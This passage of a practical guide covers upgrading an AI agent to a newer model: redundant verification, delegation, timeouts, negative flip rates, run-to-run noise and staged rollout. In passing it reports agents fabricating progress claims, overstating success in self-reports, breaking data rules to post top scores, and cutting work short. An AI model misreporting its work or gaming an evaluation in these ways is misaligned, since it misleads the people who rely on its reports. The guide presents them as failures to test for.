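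The new model runs the tests, detects the failure, edits again, reruns the tests and reports, in seven calls. The verifier then uses three calls to read the same change and run the same tests. If the prompt also contains "use a subagent to verify", the new model makes one call to launch a subagent, which makes another three to do the same check.

| Setup | Model calls | Test runs | Bug fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
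| Old model alone | 4 | 0 | No |
| Old model with verifier | 12 | 2 | Yes |
| New model with verifier | 10 | 3 | Yes |
| New model with verifier and subagent instruction | 14 | 4 | Yes |
| New model alone | 7 | 2 | Yes |

As with an outdated rule, the upgrade makes the waste hard to notice. A team that keeps only the verifier sees the number of calls fall from 12 to 10, even though seven would have been enough.

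The verifier may still catch some of the new model's mistakes. Suppose the old model leaves faults in 300 of every 1,000 tasks and the verifier catches 240 of them. The new model leaves faults in only 50, and the verifier catches 10 because the tests can't detect most of the remaining faults. At three calls per task, the verifier uses 12.5 calls for each fault it catches with the old model and 300 with the new one. That might be worthwhile for code that handles payments, but probably not for a page footer.

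### Extra checks and extra subagents

Anthropic calls this problem over-verification in its guide to Opus 5. It tells developers to remove instructions such as "include a final verification step for any non-trivial task", along with older scaffolding that adds separate verification steps. Requests to "double-check your answer" also add to the checks the model already makes. Anthropic says removing verification instructions saves tokens "with no loss in quality", but gives no figures.

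OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra similarly tests code thoroughly before considering a task complete, which can mean running broader tests than a small change needs. OpenAI's sample text keeps the required checks. Once they pass, the model may repeat or broaden testing only because of new changes, failures or unresolved concerns.

Teams can measure some of this repeated work from their logs. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) counts the tokens in each successful coding run after the first solution that passes all the tests. Even after seeing the tests pass, Gemma continues for hundreds or thousands of tokens, while Qwen and GLM stop within a hundred. Some of those tokens may go toward useful tidying, so the count is an upper limit on the waste.

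Delegation can duplicate work too. Opus 5 readily starts subagents, which suits large, independent tasks but multiplies the cost and time of small ones. Anthropic provides a sample instruction against delegating work the model could finish "in a handful of tool calls" and against using subagents to check its own work. Claude Code adds a delegation instruction for Opus 5 only if the developer uses its preset system prompt. A team that wrote its own prompt for an older model has to add one itself, and may need to update Claude Code before it can set hard limits on subagents.

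Astra may delegate less than a developer wants, so OpenAI suggests telling it to use other agents whenever that could save time or improve quality. If a team kept that instruction when moving a scaffold from Astra to Opus 5, it would be encouraging more delegation in a model whose delegation already needs to be restrained.

### Countdowns, written-out reasoning and time limits

Other parts of a scaffold depend on how the old model behaved, even though they don't repeat the model's work. Some scaffolds show the model how many tokens remain in its context window, which could help it finish before the window fills. In very long sessions, Fable 5 occasionally responds by suggesting a new session, offering to summarise and hand over, or cutting its own work short. Anthropic says that a visible countdown is the most common trigger and recommends hiding it. If the scaffold must show one, Anthropic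 suggests telling the model that it has "ample context remaining". If a developer adds that line permanently, it will be false when the window is nearly full.

Scaffolds also ask models to write out their reasoning, perhaps for a log or a later check. Opus 5, like Fable 5, may decline if a prompt, skill or tool description asks for its reasoning verbatim or in a fixed format. The API can already return a summary of the model's thinking separately from the reply, so the request may be unnecessary. Anthropic recommends reading that summary or asking for a short explanation of the answer. For example, if the shop's manager wants to audit refunds, the agent can name the policy rule it applied.

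Time limits set for the old model can be too short for the new one, which does more before it replies. A single Fable 5 request on a hard task can take many minutes at higher effort, and an autonomous run can last hours. If a turn needs eight minutes and the scaffold times out after five, three attempts take 15 minutes and produce nothing. Anthropic advises adjusting timeouts and progress indicators before switching models, and checking on long runs through scheduled jobs instead of waiting for each reply.

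Limits on reply length can also end a task early. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran several models in three coding harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug-fixing tasks scored by hidden tests. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger of their two task sets, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses. OpenCode doesn't continue a reply that reaches the output limit, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended this way failed. Replies in Claude Code reached its limit in 52 attempts, but it prompted the model to continue.

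With a higher limit, OpenCode passed 99 of 146 attempts at the affected tasks, up from 86, although chance could explain the gain. Timeouts seemed to matter less. On 45 hard tasks, a longer time limit removed every OpenCode timeout but changed the number of passes by one.

### When a separate check still helps

Anthropic's advice on verification for Fable 5 is almost the opposite of its advice for Opus 5. For long runs with Fable 5, Anthropic tells developers to have subagents check the work against the specification at regular intervals, because separate verifiers with a fresh context "tend to outperform self-critique". But the Opus 5 guide also praises that model's "effective writer-verifier patterns" when it coordinates subagents.

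The length of the job explains part of the difference. A mistake in the first hour of a ten-hour run can spoil the other nine, while a mistake in a ten-minute bug fix wastes ten minutes at most. What the verifier checks probably matters too. Rerunning tests that have already passed adds little, but a verifier that hasn't seen the writer's reasoning may notice that the writer misread the specification. In the checkout example, the verifier would be more useful if it compared the change with the developers' request.

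This is only one way to reconcile the two guides. Anthropic doesn't say how long a run must be before a verifier becomes worthwhile, and its advice covers two different models. A team that runs Opus 5 for ten hours could find support for either choice and would have to test both.

Some instructions to check work help Fable 5. Anthropic tested one that told the model to compare every progress claim with a tool result from the same session, and says it nearly eliminated fabricated status reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them.

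Small models may need checks that they can't avoid. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a harness for models that run on a laptop. It checks the working files and doesn't mark a job finished if a check fails. Turning off five of its six interventions at the end of a task lowered the average score by 0.152 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% interval 0.064 to 0.246). Putting the same instruction in the task text didn't close the gap. Checks like these also add very little overhead with a stronger model, because ordinary code can run them without calling another model.

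A scaffold step can also become useful for a different reason. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in a simple harness with and without a planning step. The step prompted the model for a plan at the start and showed it the plan again on every turn. This kept weaker models working long enough to attempt an edit, which raised both their success rate and their cost. For stronger models, accuracy changed little, but cost fell because the plan mainly cut out redundant checking after the edit. Removing the step because a new model plans well could therefore increase costs.

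### Scaffolding that became a constraint

In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) looked at how teams deal with these changes. Between February and May 2026, they interviewed 20 people from 12 organisations who build software engineering agents. They sorted the answers into themes, asked 15 of the interviewees to check the draft, and then surveyed 80 practitioners who had built such agents.

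Interviewees described agents that got better or worse after a provider updated the model, even though the team had changed nothing. One said engineering fallbacks built for a weak model "turned into shackles that constrained its performance" once the model improved. Another expected context management, context compression and fast verification to outlast the next release, but thought "shallow, surface-level scaffolding" might not. The researchers advise teams to separate the durable parts of a scaffold from those that only compensate for a model's current weaknesses, and 67.9% of survey respondents rated this effective.

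That figure measures opinion, and the study didn't compare any scaffold before and after a model swap. Fifteen of the 20 interviewees worked for large technology companies, and 55 of the 80 survey respondents came through Prolific, an online platform for recruiting participants.

The claim that fast verification is durable is compatible with Anthropic's advice for Opus 5, though the two seem to conflict. A test suite that finishes in seconds helps any model, even one that decides when to run it, while forcing a run after every edit helps only a model that wouldn't otherwise run the tests.

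Even the durable parts of a scaffold may matter less after an upgrade. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested a harness that shortens old tool results as the context fills and responds when work stalls. With a window of 20,480 tokens, these changes raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 out of 169. With a wide window, results with and without them were close on two of the three benchmarks. Fan and colleagues found that context management helps mostly by preventing overflow, so its benefit shrinks as the window grows. Opus 5 has a window of a million tokens, which many short jobs won't fill.

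### Whether scaffolds matter less for stronger models

If better models do more of the work themselves, the choice of scaffold should affect their scores less. SWE-bench results collected in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) seem to support this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 33.6% and 53.6% of the tasks depending on the scaffold, a range of 20 points. For Opus 4 and 4.5, the range was 73.2% to 77.6%, or 4.4 points.

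However, those ranges cover different scaffolds. The lowest score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet came from a June 2024 version of SWE-agent and the highest from PatchPilot, and the Opus results include neither. OpenHands and SWE-agent with added tools appear in the results for both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Sonnet 4. OpenHands led by 4 points on the older model and trailed by 2 on the newer one, so the gap narrowed far less than the full ranges suggest.

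The Opus range also mixes two models. Opus 4 scored 73.2% in one scaffold and 67.6% in another, a difference of 5.6 points, while Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in one scaffold and 77.6% in another. Guo and colleagues warn that reasoning settings and retry budgets also differ, and that the table isn't a controlled experiment.

In their data from Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work in a command line, newer models' scores differ widely between harnesses. Opus 4.6 scored between 58.0% and 76.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro between 59.4% and 80.2%. These scores come from public leaderboard entries, so the harness again isn't the only thing that varies.

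In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested the claim more directly and preregistered a prediction that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models. The study ran five models on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks involving browsing, reading files and reasoning. It compared ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls, with two scaffolds that add a planning stage. One of these also has a separate role that reviews progress.

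The table shows the percentage-point gap between the best and worst scaffolds for each Claude model, excluding attempts affected by an API fault.

| | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easier tasks) | 25 | 13 | 3 |
| Level 2 (harder tasks) | 26 | 22 | 28 |

The prediction was right for the easier tasks but wrong for the harder ones, where Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the scaffold that reviews progress. When Starace counted the faulty attempts as failures, the gap fell from 28 points to 14.

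The ReAct scaffold also had different tools, including a browser instead of web search, so the gap isn't purely an effect of planning or review. The two planning scaffolds used one set of tools and helped Opus by similar amounts. Starace also ran every model with reasoning turned off. A planning stage may help a model much less if it already thinks before it acts, so the 28 points probably overstate what the same scaffold would add to Opus 4.7 with reasoning on.

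Liu and Han reached a different result in October 2026, partly because they measured how much scores vary by chance. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent, then repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed a median of 13% of task outcomes, the same as rerunning the same harness. Switching models changed 26%. Opus 5.5 passed 36 to 38 tasks in each harness.

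That doesn't show that harnesses have no effect. With 45 tasks, the comparison would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time. Less capable models also showed some clear effects in both directions. OpenCode did worst with Qwen3.8-27B, for example, but led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

Two other comparisons leave the question open. *Harness-Bench* (2026) covers ten models and seven harnesses. On one measure of success, stronger models varied less between harnesses (a correlation of -0.73), but on the rate of full marks the correlation was slightly positive (0.16). *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compares 66 combinations of model and harness and finds that the best harness for a model depends on the task. It counts only one run per task, so some of those differences could be due to chance.

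A Gemma model with about two billion parameters scored 0.821 in Mingbird and 0.271 in the best of three rival harnesses, according to Wang and Huang, who built Mingbird and ran the comparison themselves. Very small models therefore seem to rely heavily on their scaffolds, but the evidence doesn't show that this reliance declines steadily as models get stronger. A scaffold's effect also depends on the task and on whether the scaffold provides something the model lacks.

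The more useful evidence on duplicated steps comes from removing parts of one scaffold. Liu and Han removed Claude Code's file-editing tools, then its shell, and also tested a release from a year earlier. Each time, Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual 35 or 36 passes out of 45. They didn't remove a verifier, but the result suggests that a strong model can work around a missing part.

The choice of scaffold can still affect cost even when it barely affects the score. Liu and Han found that GLM-5.3-Flash cost 4.28 yuan per solved task in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in the pass rate. Newer versions of a scaffold aren't necessarily better. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code with the same model on 50 tasks. They found no significant improvement in the share of bugs fixed,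 though later releases used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls.

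## Testing an agent after a model swap

The shop can't tell from published results whether its own agent will get worse after an upgrade, so it has to run the old and new models on the same test cases and compare the results case by case. An overall score can hide cases that the new model breaks, because it rises whenever the model fixes more cases than it breaks.

### How an average hides negative flips

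The negative flip rate is the share of the old model's correct cases that the new model gets wrong:

`negative flip rate = cases right before and wrong now / cases right before`

Suppose the shop has 500 test cases. The old model gets 400 of them right and the new model gets 430.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 375 | 25 | 400 |
| Old model wrong | 55 | 45 | 100 |
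| Total | 430 | 70 | 500 |

Accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, but 25 of the 400 cases that used to pass now fail, a negative flip rate of 6.25%. If all 25 are questions about refunds, the upgrade may hurt the shop more than it helps.

You can tell very little from the two accuracy figures about how many cases broke. The new model could have reached 430 by fixing 30 cases and breaking none, or by fixing all 100 of the old failures and breaking 70 others. Any negative flip rate from 0% to 17.5% is compatible with the same six-point gain.

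Researchers define the rate in two ways. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the cases the old model got right, as in the formula above. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) divides by all cases, which would give 5% for the shop.

Echterhoff and colleagues showed that a model upgrade can break many individual cases even when average accuracy barely changes. When they moved from Llama 1 to Llama 2, accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding, rose from 72.74% to 72.91%, but 10.27% of all cases flipped from right to wrong. Slightly more must have flipped the other way. Upgrades that brought larger gains tended to break fewer cases. Moving from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, two small Microsoft models, raised accuracy by eight points and broke 3.09% of cases.

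These models are old, and the researchers trained each one on the task instead of carrying a prompt over. The results show that upgrades break individual cases, but not that old prompts are the cause. Extra training cut negative flips by up to 40%, but that isn't an option for a developer who calls a hosted model.

They also argue for counting cases where both models are wrong in different ways, because people learn to work around familiar mistakes. If the shop's staff know that the agent always misquotes one delivery fee, they can check for that, but they won't be checking for a new mistake in the return deadline.

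### The same prompt on successive models

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) comes closer to a real model swap because it kept the prompts fixed and changed only the model. Each model graded passages from 0 to 3 for relevance to a search query, and the researchers compared its grades with human ones. One prompt, UMBRELA, asks for a grade directly. The other, EXAM, has the model rate how well the passage answers a list of questions, then converts those ratings into a grade.

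The table shows some of their results. The accuracy figures are averages over the two test sets, and the last column is an estimate from the other two.

| Upgrade | Prompt | Accuracy before and after | Negative flips, share of all cases | Share of the old model's correct cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 to 3.5 Flash Lite | UMBRELA | 53% to 58% | 5.7% | about 11% |
| Gemini 3.7 to 3.8 Flash | UMBRELA | 48% to 49% | 2.3% | about 5% |
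| Gemini 2.5 to 3.5 Flash | UMBRELA | 43% to 50% | 4.8% | about 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 to 3.5 Flash | EXAM | 49% to 53% | 11.5% | about 24% |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | UMBRELA | 58% to 37% | 28.0% | about 48% |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | EXAM | 45% to 48% | 11.5% | about 26% |
| Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 | UMBRELA | 59% to 46% | 22.6% | about 38% |

The paper describes its percentages as shares of the judgements that the old model got right, but its accuracy figures rule that out. GPT-4o Mini was right 58% of the time under UMBRELA, so losing 28% of those judgements could lower accuracy by at most 16 points, but it fell by 21. The percentages are consistent with the accuracy figures only if they are shares of all cases, so the upgrades broke about twice as many working cases as the paper's description implies.

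The GPT Mini results are the most useful for anyone reusing a prompt after an upgrade. The same upgrade lowered accuracy by 21 points with one prompt and raised it by almost four with the other. A developer couldn't have predicted from a benchmark score for GPT-5 Mini whether accuracy would rise or fall.

Yu and colleagues also looked at why judgements went wrong across the Gemini Flash versions. Under UMBRELA, the newer model gave too much weight to one keyword or detail in 31% of the flips and applied the criteria too strictly in another 14%. Under EXAM, it graded marginally relevant passages as irrelevant in 33% of the flips and gave a grade that contradicted its own sound reasoning in 18%. The strictness looks like literal reading, but Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the models in the study, sorted the errors into these categories, and the researchers checked only 50 cases by hand.

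The study covers one task, which doesn't involve tools. The researchers repeated the Gemini runs three times and found that average accuracy barely varied, but they don't report how many individual judgements changed between repeats. Some of the smaller flip rates could therefore reflect a fair amount of random variation.

Many teams use a model to grade their agent's answers. The study shows that if they upgrade the grader at the same time as the agent's model, they may not be able to tell whether a score fell because the agent got worse or because the grader got stricter. Keeping the old grader until the comparison is finished avoids this problem.

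*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) compared the output format of seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6, using 25 prompts for code that handles authentication, data validation and structured output. The SQL and authentication functions stayed fairly stable, while JSON tasks changed more. Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra metadata, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and two models added explanations to replies meant to contain only code. Any of these changes could break a program that reads the reply, even if a person would find the answer good.

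The researchers ran each prompt three to five times by hand in Claude's web interface and reported no failure rates. In some comparisons, they tested a small model against a large one instead of a model against its successor. The study is most useful as a list of format failures to test for.

### Predicting which cases will break

A team could run fewer tests if it could predict which results an upgrade was likely to change. Sheng and Lu tried to predict this for five upgrades of small open models. In one example, Qwen 2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal, while Qwen 3 chose the howler monkey. The researchers tested several possible warning signs, including the new model's confidence in its answer and how differently the old and new models rated the same text.

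No single sign worked best for every task and upgrade. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, low confidence ranked a flipped case above an unflipped one 82% to 85% of the time when the researchers included only cases they knew the old model had got right. When they included every case, as a team without an answer key would have to, the figure fell to between 59% and 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

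They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Only one of the three examples they describe showed a clear gain, of 1.8 points on a set of 164 coding problems, or about three problems. Sending requests back fixes some flips but loses answers that only the new model gets right. Most of the warning signs require access to a model's internals, which hosted models don't provide, so a team using a hosted model has to run the cases.

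### A procedure for the swap

A team can test a model swap in seven steps:

1. Pin the old version and record a baseline.
2. Change only the model and whatever its API forces.
3. Keep the effort setting the same, then try the other levels.
4. Repeat the runs.
5. Compare the results case by case.
6. Read the transcripts of the cases that flipped.
7. Release the new version in stages, with a way back.

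A pinned version is a fixed, dated model identifier that an application keeps calling until its developer changes it. If the version isn't pinned, the provider may replace the model during the baseline runs. The baseline should include the prompt, the tool descriptions, the settings, the scores and the full transcript of every run, because a team that saves only scores can't count needless searches later.

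Pinning a model identifier doesn't keep everything behind it the same. Chishti and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on three bugs in August 2025, one of which misrouted up to 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests without any change to the API. In their own tests, a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every check one day and failed one the next, although a single failure could easily be chance. If a team recorded its baseline in March and tests the new model in June, it may mistake a change in the service for an effect of the new model. Running both models on the same days, in alternating order, reduces this risk.

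The second step is harder when the new API rejects something the old scaffold relied on. Suppose the shop's old model accepts a prefilled opening for its reply and the new model doesn't. The shop could first remove the prefill on the old model and record a second baseline. If the JSON breaks in that baseline, removing the prefill is the cause. If it breaks only after the swap, the new model is a more likely cause. The same approach works for forced tool calls, as long as the old model can run without them.

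The prompt should stay the same for the first comparison, even if the team already knows which lines it wants to delete. If the model and the prompt change together, the team can't tell which one caused a difference in the results.

The effort setting needs two comparisons. The first runs both models at the same level. The second runs the new model at every level and records accuracy, cost and time for each, because a level can mean something different on the new model. The shop might find that the new model at "low" is as accurate as the old one at "high" for half the price.

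If the team picks the best of five levels on one set of cases, some of that level's lead will be luck. The team should confirm the choice on cases it hasn't used yet. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) similarly recommends testing every update on both a permanent set of cases and a fresh one.

### How much changes when nothing has changed

Agents often give different results on identical runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran six combinations of model and scaffold on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times at each of two settings. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination and setting.

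Setting the temperature to 0, which is supposed to remove randomness from the model's choice of words, didn't stop runs from diverging. In one pair of runs at that setting, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and fixed the bug.

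Individual cases can vary between runs even when the average is steady. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five identical runs of GLM-5.1, an open model, on 32 test points. The overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but 16 of the test points passed in some runs and failed in others. Of the rest, 15 passed every time and one failed every time. Comparing two of these runs would therefore show three to five negative flips on average, even without an upgrade.

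The reason is that an unreliable case can pass once and fail once by luck. If both models pass a case with probability p, the chance of a false negative flip from one run of each is

`p × (1 - p)`

A case that passes 90% of the time on both models has a 9% chance of a negative flip, meaning that it passes on the old model and fails on the new one. The chance is 25% for a case that passes half the time. If 100 of the shop's 500 cases pass 80% of the time on both models, those cases alone would produce about 16 negative flips, so most of the 25 in the earlier example could be noise.

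The simplest check is to run the old model twice and count the cases whose results change. If, of the cases that passed in the first run, 16 fail in the second and 25 fail with the new model, the upgrade probably accounts for only about nine of the 25 failures. This is a rough estimate, since the new model may be more or less consistent than the old one.

To find out which cases those are, the team can run each of the 25 five more times on both models. It should leave out the original runs, because it chose these cases for having passed once and failed once. If the old model passes a case all five times and the new one fails it all five times, the flip is almost certainly real, since chance would produce that result at most once in 1,024 for a case whose pass rate hadn't changed. A drop from five passes to three could still be chance. This takes 250 runs, compared with 5,000 for repeating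 the whole set five times on both models, but it will miss some cases that became less reliable and happened to pass the first time.

Measuring a small change in the average takes far more runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many complete passes over the 500 tasks each agent needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Their figures correspond approximately to

`passes per agent = 15.7 × (s / d)^2`

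where s is the standard deviation between identical runs and d is the difference to detect, both in percentage points. With a typical s of 1.5, a two-point difference takes nine passes and a one-point difference takes 36. For two agents, the latter comes to 36,000 attempts at a task. The models in the study solved between 16% and 64% of the tasks on average, and a stronger model may vary less, so a team should measure s for its own agent.

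In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times. They then moved the three agents to a larger model from one of the same families. The larger model produced better programs on average, but the gain was smaller than the typical variation between identical runs. A team that ran each model once would have got a better program from the smaller one 28% of the time.

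By the same arithmetic, averaging three runs of each model would reduce the chance of picking the wrong one to about 16%, and averaging nine would reduce it to about 4%. The gain was also more than twice as large with one agent as with the other two, so another team's result with the same two models may not carry over to a different scaffold. The swap was to a larger model, not a later version, but the problem of telling a real gain from chance is the same.

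### What to compare

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends comparing outcomes case by case. Cases vary in difficulty, and matching each case with itself removes most of that variation. In the shop's example, treating the two scores as separate samples gives a gain of six points with a margin of error of about 4.6. Matching the cases reduces the margin to about 3.5 without any extra runs.

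The comparison should also cover the agent's behaviour as well as its answers, because an agent can run a search every time a user says hello and still pass. A program can count most of the behaviours below from the logs.

| Behaviour | Cases that reveal it | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Needless tool calls | Greetings, thanks and questions the conversation has already answered | Share with any tool call |
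| Missed tool calls | Questions whose answer is only in the knowledge base | Share with no tool call |
| Unrequested edits | Requests for advice, and small fixes | Files and lines changed beyond the request |
| Pauses for approval | Tasks the agent already has permission to finish | Share that stop with a question |
| Output length | All cases | The median, and the length that the longest 10% exceed |
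| Cost | All cases | Total spending divided by cases passed |

Most of these also need cases where the opposite behaviour is correct. An agent that never pauses does perfectly on tasks it already has permission to finish, but it may also issue a £900 refund that a manager was supposed to approve. The shop therefore needs some cases where the agent should stop and ask.

A team that can't run thousands of coding tasks can still detect large changes in behaviour with a small test. In the earlier invented example, the shop's emphatic line made the old model search on 27% of the messages that needed no search, such as greetings, and the new model on 62%. Sending 40 such messages to each model would show that difference about nine times in ten.

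The cost of a run depends partly on caching, because providers charge less for input they have already processed and can serve from a cache. At list prices, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that the same job on the same model cost $0.08 a run with one agent and $1.86 with another. Most of the difference came from how much of the input was cached. A model swap can also change that amount, so the team should compare bills as well as token counts.

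Abbas and colleagues suggest a simple way to detect changes in what an agent decides to do. Each version's response to a request gets a label, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. The measure is the share of requests whose label changes:

`drift = requests with a different type of outcome / all requests`

If the new agent answers 30 of 500 requests that the old one passed to a person, and nothing else changes, drift is 6%. Some of those changes may be improvements, so someone has to review them. The measure also misses answers that become wrong without changing type, so the team has to score correctness separately. *RADE* is a conceptual paper and doesn't report trying this on a real upgrade.

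A team should group its results by risk before deciding whether to release. Each group can then have its own threshold, so that a gain in one doesn't hide a failure in another. Chishti and colleagues give the example of more than 95% of database tests passed, every JSON reply in the right format, and no security violations. *AgentDevel* (2026) uses flips for the same purpose when the agent itself changes, and discards any version that doesn't pass its check. A team that applied this to model swaps would have to allow for chance, because a limit of zero flips would block nearly every release, even one that changed nothing.

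### Failures too rare for an ordinary test

A threshold of "no security violations" sounds strict, but its meaning depends on the number of runs. If a failure happens with probability p on each run, the chance of seeing none in n runs is

`(1 - p)^n`

A failure that happens 1% of the time has about a 4.9% chance of never appearing in 300 runs (0.99^300). After 300 runs without a failure, the team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no more than about 1%. With 100 runs, it would miss a 1% failure 37% of the time, and after 25 clean runs, the true rate could still be as high as 11% at the same confidence level.

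As in the earlier example of deleted files, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs, so showing that a failure happens less than once in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000 clean runs. If one failure appears in 300 runs, the limit rises from about 1% to about 1.6%.

The calculation assumes that the runs are a fair sample of what the agent will encounter. Running ten prompts 30 times each gives 300 runs, but they reveal little about how the agent will handle an eleventh prompt. The calculation also doesn't compare the models. Both could finish 300 runs without a failure even if the old one fails once in 10,000 conversations and the new one once in 150.

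Teams can learn more from each run by building cases that are likely to trigger the failure. To test for unauthorised refunds, the shop could write conversations in which an angry customer claims that a manager has already approved one. The failure rate in these cases won't match the rate in ordinary use, but a difference between the two models would still be useful to know. Where a failure would do serious harm, a limit in the refund tool's code is safer than relying on tests, however many runs pass.

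### Reading the cases that flipped

When a case's result changes, the transcript often shows why. The new model may have made a real mistake, but the case may also have failed because a request timed out or the test expected the old model's wording. In the earlier code review example, the new agent failed cases because it followed the severity filter that the old one had partly ignored.

Sometimes the old and new models respond differently and the team has to decide which response it wants. When Chishti and colleagues gave models a prompt with missing data, Haiku 3.5 generated the JSON anyway, while Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned it empty, citing security concerns. This change would be a regression for a team that needs a complete file but an improvement for one that worries about invented records. The team may also have no test for something the old model did without being asked,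 so it's worth reading some transcripts of cases that passed.

The best results need to be checked as carefully as the negative flips. In the main experiment by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 10 of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, for example by training on data meant only for evaluation. Those 10 runs included the seven highest scores. A team that reads only negative flips could mistake a rule violation for an improvement from the upgrade.

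An agent's own report doesn't reliably show whether it succeeded either. Jarmak gives an example of a model that submitted work in every trial but solved only 44% of the tasks, as measured by an outside check. For the shop, a reply such as "I've processed your refund" should pass only if the refund appears in the payment system.

Once the team has a likely cause, it can change one thing, such as a line in the prompt, and rerun all the tests to check whether the fix broke something else.

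### Releasing in stages

Test cases never cover everything customers ask, so the last check has to use real requests. The shop could begin by sending copies of live messages to the new model without showing customers its replies or letting it issue refunds. This is safe, but it can't show how a customer would have answered the new model's questions.

The shop could then move 5% of conversations to the new model, then 25%, then all of them. Each conversation should stay with one model, since switching halfway through would mix their effects. If the shop handles 20,000 conversations a week, a week at 5% covers 1,000. In that week, a failure that affects one conversation in 100 would happen about ten times, while one that affects one in 1,000 would have a 63% chance of happening at least once. To notice these failures, the shop should keep counting tool calls, pauses and costs, along with complaints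 and requests for a human.

The team should decide in advance which results would make it stop the upgrade. For example, it could return to the old model if the share of conversations that end with a request for a human rises by more than two percentage points. Otherwise, it's tempting to explain away a bad result after weeks of work on the upgrade.

Rolling back to the old model means restoring its prompt, tool descriptions and settings too. If the shop has rewritten its prompt for the new model and changes only the model name back, the old model will run on instructions that nobody has tested with it. Any notes or files that the new model saved will also remain.

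Returning to the old model also causes negative flips. In tests by Yu and colleagues, moving from Llama 3 to 3.1 under UMBRELA broke 6.7% of cases, but moving back would break 21.8%. The shop should go back if the new failures are serious, but it will lose the new model's improvements.

*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) notes that if a regulated product's behaviour changes significantly, the product may need a new assessment or its maker may have to notify the regulator. A hospital's supplier may therefore need months for an upgrade that the shop could finish in two weeks.

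### When the old version retires

On a hosted service, pinning a model version can only delay a swap, because providers retire old models and requests to the pinned version then fail. A team that runs an open model on its own hardware can keep the same version for as long as it likes.

The team also can't go back to the old model after it retires. Suppose the shop's old model retires on 1 March, and the shop needs three weeks for testing, two for fixes and four for a staged release. It would have to start by the end of December to finish on time, and earlier if it wants to use the new model for all its traffic for a few weeks while it can still switch back. If it starts in late February, it will have to release the new model to everyone at once, and its only fallback will be another model it hasn't tested.

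The baseline also becomes less useful once the old model is retired. The shop can still grade its saved transcripts in new ways, but it can't rerun the old model to check whether a flip was chance or to see how that model would have handled a case added later. It is therefore worth running the old model on as many cases as the budget allows while it is still available, and repeating the most important ones several times.

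## Whether to port, trim or rewrite the old prompt

Once the tests show which cases the new model breaks, the team can port, trim or rewrite the old prompt. Porting means keeping all of it and patching whatever fails. Trimming means removing instructions one group at a time and retesting. Rewriting means starting from the shortest prompt that does the job and adding a line only when the new model fails without it.

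### Steps, cost and risk

Porting is the quickest option. The shop runs its 500 cases with the old prompt, finds what caused the new failures and changes one line for each cause. With three causes, that takes about 2,000 runs, 500 at the start and 500 after each patch. But the prompt keeps every line that is useless or slightly harmful, because nobody traces a failed case to those lines. Most patches also add text, so the prompt is longer by the next upgrade.

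The shop trims the prompt by first sorting the prompt's lines into groups by purpose, such as searching, tone and refunds. It then removes one group and reruns the cases. If the results are no worse, the group stays out. Otherwise, the shop puts the group back, or splits it in half and tests each half. Testing eight groups takes at least 4,500 runs.

The removals have to be cumulative. Suppose two lines both contain the instruction to mention the return deadline. Removing either one changes nothing, because the other is still there. A team that tests each removal against the full prompt would delete both lines, and the agent might then stop mentioning the deadline. If the first line stays out while the team tests removing the second, the team can see the agent omit the deadline.

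Small losses can also add up. If each of eight removals lowers the score by half a point, a test of 500 cases probably won't detect any of the losses, but the final prompt will score four points lower. The team should therefore finish by comparing the trimmed prompt with the original over several runs.

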